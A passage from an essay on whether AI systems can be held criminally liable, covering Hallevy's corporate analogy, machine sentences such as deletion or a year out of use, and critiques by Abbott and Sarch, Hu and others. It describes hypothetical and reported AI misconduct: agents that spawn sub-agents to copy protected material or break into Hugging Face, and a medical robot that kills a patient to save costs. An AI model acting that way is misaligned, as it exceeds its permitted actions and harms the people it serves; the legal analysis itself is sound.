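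Krook's result for the developer in this scenario may be too generous, because it assumes that the developer could not have foreseen the agent's behaviour. Whether the developer could have foreseen it depends on what had happened before. A developer that has already lost control of its agents dozens of times should expect it to happen again.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to find the human fault behind such cases without making the machine a legal person. Courts would examine how an AI system pursues goals, how it predicts results and what safety measures it contains, as indirect evidence of human intent, foresight and care. A causal graph would then show how developers, users and machines each contributed to the harm. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts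 of protected material, and the user's innocent request hides the choices of whoever built the system to work that way.

The proposal is more convincing on care than on intent. People decide which safeguards to install and whether to watch the alarms, so a weak safety system is fairly direct evidence of how careful they were. In the Hugging Face case, the missing safeguards and the late discovery would be relevant evidence against OpenAI. But an agent can pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The agents' determination to get into Hugging Face is therefore poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them there, and a court that relied on it would risk convicting people on the basis of intentions they never had.

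Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam object that Hallevy's models don't account for how many people build an AI system. They imagine a self-driving car that kills a woman. Its software comes from a company with 2,000 programmers around the world, and its hardware from a low-cost manufacturer with a history of breaking safety rules. They argue that the models would not cover the manufacturer at all. They also point out that anyone may change and redistribute open-source software, so a stranger may have altered the program after its release. They consider the models a good starting point, but say courts cannot apply them without a review of existing criminal law.

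The objection about the manufacturer seems fixable, because negligence isn't inherently limited to programmers and users. The 2,000 programmers are a harder problem. Each may have written a few harmless lines, and none may have known enough to foresee the death. If a court has to find one person with a guilty mind, it may find nobody, although the company as a whole could easily have prevented the accident. California avoided this difficulty by suing OpenAI itself, since a company can be responsible for what thousands of employees did together.

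## Whether a robot can be punished as a corporation is

Prosecutors can charge a company with a crime, and Hallevy treats this as the precedent for convicting machines. The end of the Akron article recounts how corporations came under criminal law. They have existed in their modern form since the fourteenth century, but for hundreds of years the law followed a Roman maxim that a corporate body cannot commit a crime. An English court departed from it in 1635, in *Langforth Bridge*. Hallevy thinks this was bound to happen, because corporations took a full part in human life and were already committing crimes or being used to commit them. Lawyers then found ways to attribute both elements of a crime to something with neither body nor soul. He thinks this solution worked and still works well.

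He argues that AI entities are now in the same position, since they play a growing part in human activity, have no soul, and in some cases have no body. He concludes that "there is no substantive legal difference" between convicting a corporation and convicting an AI entity (quoted in Abbott and Sarch, 2019, *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*). The comparison seems at first to favour the machine, because a factory robot has its own arm and sensors and some programs can make plans, whereas a corporation can act only when somebody acts on its behalf. A court that convicts corporations can hardly refuse to convict a robot merely because the robot is not human.

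Hallevy accepts that liability may come with rights. In an email reproduced in HotAir's *When robots break the law*, he describes the criminal liability of corporations as part of a "deal" that also gives them basic rights. A corporation can sue people, other corporations and even its own shareholders, so if AI entities got the same deal, a robot might one day sue its owner.

### Sentences for machines

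Courts had to adapt human punishments to corporations, which can pay a fine but cannot go to prison. Hallevy proposes adapting these punishments to machines in three steps. He asks what a punishment fundamentally means for a human, how it would affect an AI entity, and which practical measure would have the same meaning for that entity.

The death penalty takes a person's life and makes further crimes impossible. An AI entity's "life" is its existence as an independent entity, so the equivalent penalty is deleting the software that controls it. Prison takes away liberty. A medical robot's liberty is its freedom to take part in operations, and a factory robot's is its freedom to manufacture, so the equivalent of a prison term is taking the machine out of use for a fixed period. Community service is compulsory work for the public, which a robot can do as easily as it works for its owner. Most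 AI entities have no money to pay a fine, but a court could make them work off the fine instead. A suspended sentence needs only an entry in the criminal records, provided the authorities can identify the machine exactly.

That last condition can be hard to meet. A robot with a serial number is easy to identify, but a program may be running in thousands of copies. If a court deletes one copy, the others can go on committing the same crime, so the sentence is not final in the way an execution is. If it deletes them all, it also destroys copies that did nothing wrong. The labour sentences have a different problem. When a robot spends a month clearing snow for the town, its owner loses a month of its work, so the sentence falls on the owner, much as a fine would.

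### A year out of use

Suppose a court convicts the medical robot that knowingly gave a patient a fatal drug to avoid paying for expensive care, and sentences it to a year out of use. The robot cannot harm anybody during that year, so the sentence incapacitates it. But other hospitals may have robots with the same software, and those robots will go on weighing patients' lives against the cost of treatment. A safety regulator could protect more people by taking every robot of that type out of use, without waiting for a trial.

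A human prisoner may learn a trade or come to regret the crime, but the robot will come back after a year with the same priorities unless engineers change them. According to HotAir, Hallevy writes in his book that rehabilitation and incapacitation can both apply to AI entities. Retraining could well rehabilitate this robot, perhaps more reliably than prison reforms people. But the engineers could start retraining it on the day of the death, and a conviction would not help them do it.

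Deterrence is harder to achieve. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Abbott and Sarch quote, argues that it works only on agents who can see that their choices resemble ones that others were punished for. Abbott and Sarch accept that AI as currently built and imagined would probably not respond to punishment. They think a sentence could still deter the humans around the machine, since developers, owners and users would lose the income from it. The hospital, for example, would lose the use of its robot for a year. Designers could also build an AI system that changes its behaviour after a conviction, but Abbott and Sarch suspect it would be more effective to program the system to obey the law in the first place.

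An essay in Fortune (2015) is more optimistic, arguing that humans, corporations and intelligent machines all have goals, at least in the context of a crime, and that punishments relate to those goals. The medical robot's goal was to save money, which it cannot do while it stands in a storeroom. But the threat of being stored can influence the robot only if the robot considers it before giving the drug. Otherwise, the punishment only stops the robot from operating.

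Retribution means giving offenders what they deserve, and it is hard to see what a robot deserves if it cannot experience loss. Still, the legal scholar Christina Mulligan has argued that revenge against robots can satisfy the people they harm. Abbott and Sarch take this seriously, partly because people who see robots as blameworthy may lose respect for the law if it never condemns them. But they warn that punishing a machine to satisfy such feelings comes close to mob justice, and that popularity does not make a punishment just. The patient's family might also want to know who let the robot count the cost of care, and they would not learn that from a verdict against the robot.

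Ying Hu, who defends criminal liability for some robots in *Robot Criminals* (2019), faults Hallevy for not asking whether the reasons for punishing people apply to robots. The criticism fits the Akron article fairly well, since Hallevy spends much more of it on adapting criminal sentences to robots than on what those sentences would achieve. It is less fair to the 2015 book, where Hallevy uses part of the last chapter to discuss retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation and their relevance to AI.

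Hu also requires more of a robot than Hallevy, who considers moral understanding unnecessary. Abbott and Sarch report that Hu would hold a robot liable only if it can make nontrivial moral decisions, can communicate them to humans, and is allowed to act without immediate human supervision. The medical robot might qualify if it could explain its choice, because it weighed a life against an expense and acted on the result, but a robot vacuum cleaner would not. Giannini nevertheless classes both Hu and Hallevy as expansionists, and Abbott and Sarch as moderates.

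### The people inside a corporation

Unlike a robot, a corporation consists of people. If a sales manager bribes an official to win a contract for the company, a court can treat the manager's intention as the company's own. This rule, which American lawyers call *respondeat superior*, applies when an employee acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Employees can read about the company's conviction and change how they behave, and the state can also prosecute the manager.

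Abbott and Sarch consider using the same rule for machines, so that a court would attribute the intentions of developers, owners or users to the AI system. They see that it fails in the cases that matter most, which they call "Hard AI Crimes". In these, a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but nobody can identify a human who acted with a guilty mind, so there is no human intention to attribute to the machine. If a developer did intend the harm, the rule would work, but prosecutors could charge the developer directly.

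Hallevy could reply that a machine does not need human thoughts attributed to it if it has a mind of its own. That is consistent with his direct liability model, but it loses much of the support he wanted from the comparison with corporations. Courts convict a corporation under a rule that treats human thoughts as the corporation's, which is no evidence that a machine has thoughts of its own. A prosecutor would still have to prove the robot's knowledge or intent from its behaviour and records.

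Hu has a better version of the comparison, which Abbott and Sarch also describe. Hu argues that a robot's moral algorithms function like a corporation's internal decision structure, so an act that follows from them would be the robot's own intentional act. Some corporate crimes do seem to come from the structure. If a chemical firm's procedures send every safety warning to an unstaffed office, the firm may cause a disaster although no employee behaved very badly. Even then, managers can rewrite the procedures after a conviction. A robot usually depends on its developers to change its algorithms, so a court that wanted better algorithms would have to put pressure on the developers.

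A legislature could avoid the requirement of a guilty mind by creating strict liability offences that only AI systems can commit. Lawyers often object to strict liability because it condemns people who are not at fault. Abbott and Sarch think this objection is much weaker here, since they see no reason to believe that AI systems have interests that unjust punishment could harm. But even a strict liability offence normally requires a voluntary act, and it is doubtful whether a system without mental states can perform one, so the legislature might have to change that requirement too.

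Abbott and Sarch conclude that AI should not be punished, although they think there is a coherent theoretical case for it. Punishing AI would require radical legal changes and might have significant drawbacks, including harm to innocent people who own or rely on the machines. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability. Their conclusion damages Hallevy's case more than a flat denial that machines can be guilty would, because they accept much of the theory and still oppose punishing machines.

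*The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) summarises a proposal by the German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend, who would instead hold a corporation criminally liable for what its robots do, much as the law holds it liable for its employees. The corporation would be liable only if humans acting for it were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot. In the hospital case, the defendant would be the manufacturer or the company that runs the hospital. Either would have money for a fine and staff who could fix the other robots.

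This is a more natural use of the precedent than Hallevy's. It leaves harm unpunished when nobody was careless, but it is not clear that such harm calls for punishment rather than just compensation. Gless and Whalen-Bridge themselves advise against expecting too much from criminal law in controlling new technology.

### Companies without people

Critics also fear that a convicted machine would shield its makers. Supporters of legal personhood for AI sometimes present something similar as an advantage. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* reports the argument that AI systems with this status could absorb liability for actions that no human directly intended. Hallevy answers that the machine's guilt adds to any human guilt and does not replace it. That is a good answer in law, but it may not hold in practice. A prosecutor who can convict a robot quickly may be less willing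 to pursue a long case against its manufacturer, so the manufacturer's lawyers will gladly help convict the robot.

The danger grows if the machine can own a company. According to a June 2026 note by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has introduced legislation for a "non-human corporation" that could own property, hire workers, make contracts and sue, without needing any human shareholders. Such a corporation could pay a fine from its own funds, and Hallevy says a fine would work on an AI entity with its own funds exactly as it does on a person. But a developer could also place a risky AI agent in a corporation with very little money, and after a crime the court could take only that money. As a partial remedy, Abbott and Sarch mention requiring some AI systems to have a minimum amount of capital behind them.

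The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, worries about successful corporations with "no human behind" them that lobby politicians and sue people. Corporate punishment works because a fine eventually affects people, through lower dividends, lost bonuses or a new chief executive, but if a company has no people, the fine may affect nobody.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person, and the distinction exposes a further weakness in the comparison. The law creates "fictional" persons, such as corporations, to organise relations between people. It recognises "non-fictional" persons, such as human beings, because of what they are. When a country grants personhood to a river, the legal person is strictly an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river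 itself remains an object. If robots became persons in the way corporations are, the offender might likewise be a legal body that people had set up around the robot, rather than the robot itself.

Hallevy wants to convict the robot itself based on its own knowledge and intentions, so it seems more like a human defendant than a corporate one. Yet the rights he mentions in his "deal" are those of a corporation. Human beings also have rights to life and to freedom from slavery, which would be very hard to reconcile with deleting or owning a robot. A guilty mind does not automatically give a robot such rights, but Hallevy cannot rule them out just by pointing to corporations, whose guilt has a different basis.

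Personhood need not lead to punishment either. In the Oxford dissertation *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, Rivers (2026) argues for making autonomous weapons legal persons with a duty not to direct attacks against civilians. Rivers bases this duty on the weapon's role as a "quasi-employee" of a military enterprise, and combines it with stricter liability for defective products. The comparison with employment suggests holding the organisation that uses the weapon liable, since employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Rivers does not assume that the weapons can feel anything, and titles a section on one imagined case "Punishment is no good (in Massacre)".

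### A proposal or a warning

It is not obvious how much Hallevy wants robots to be convicted. He ends the Akron article with a proposal, writing that it would be outrageous to leave AI entities outside human law, as corporations once were, and asking what else is needed. He is more hesitant in the preface to the 2015 book, which sounds more like a warning to legislators than a proposal. He writes that perhaps machines should not be liable, "at least yet", and calls their liability an "odd and weird consequence", though an inevitable one under the present definitions.

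Hallevy's warning depends on the word "inevitable", and his own history of corporations counts against it. For centuries courts had definitions of crimes but did not apply them to corporations. That changed because judges decided to attribute human acts and thoughts to corporations, and they could have decided otherwise. Judges have not made a similar decision about machines. Alexander and colleagues find that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on their status. They expect this to cause more trouble as AI becomes more autonomous, and think some advanced systems might eventually have to count as persons, but they present that as a choice for the law to make.

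If legislators do nothing, machines will most likely stay outside criminal law. Hallevy's thesis is more useful as a proposal, which a legislature can judge by what the convictions would achieve. By that measure the year out of use does poorly, because almost all of its effect would come from grounding the robot, retraining it or costing its owner money. The words "at least yet" suggest that the balance could change as machines change, but the preface gives no way to tell when it has.
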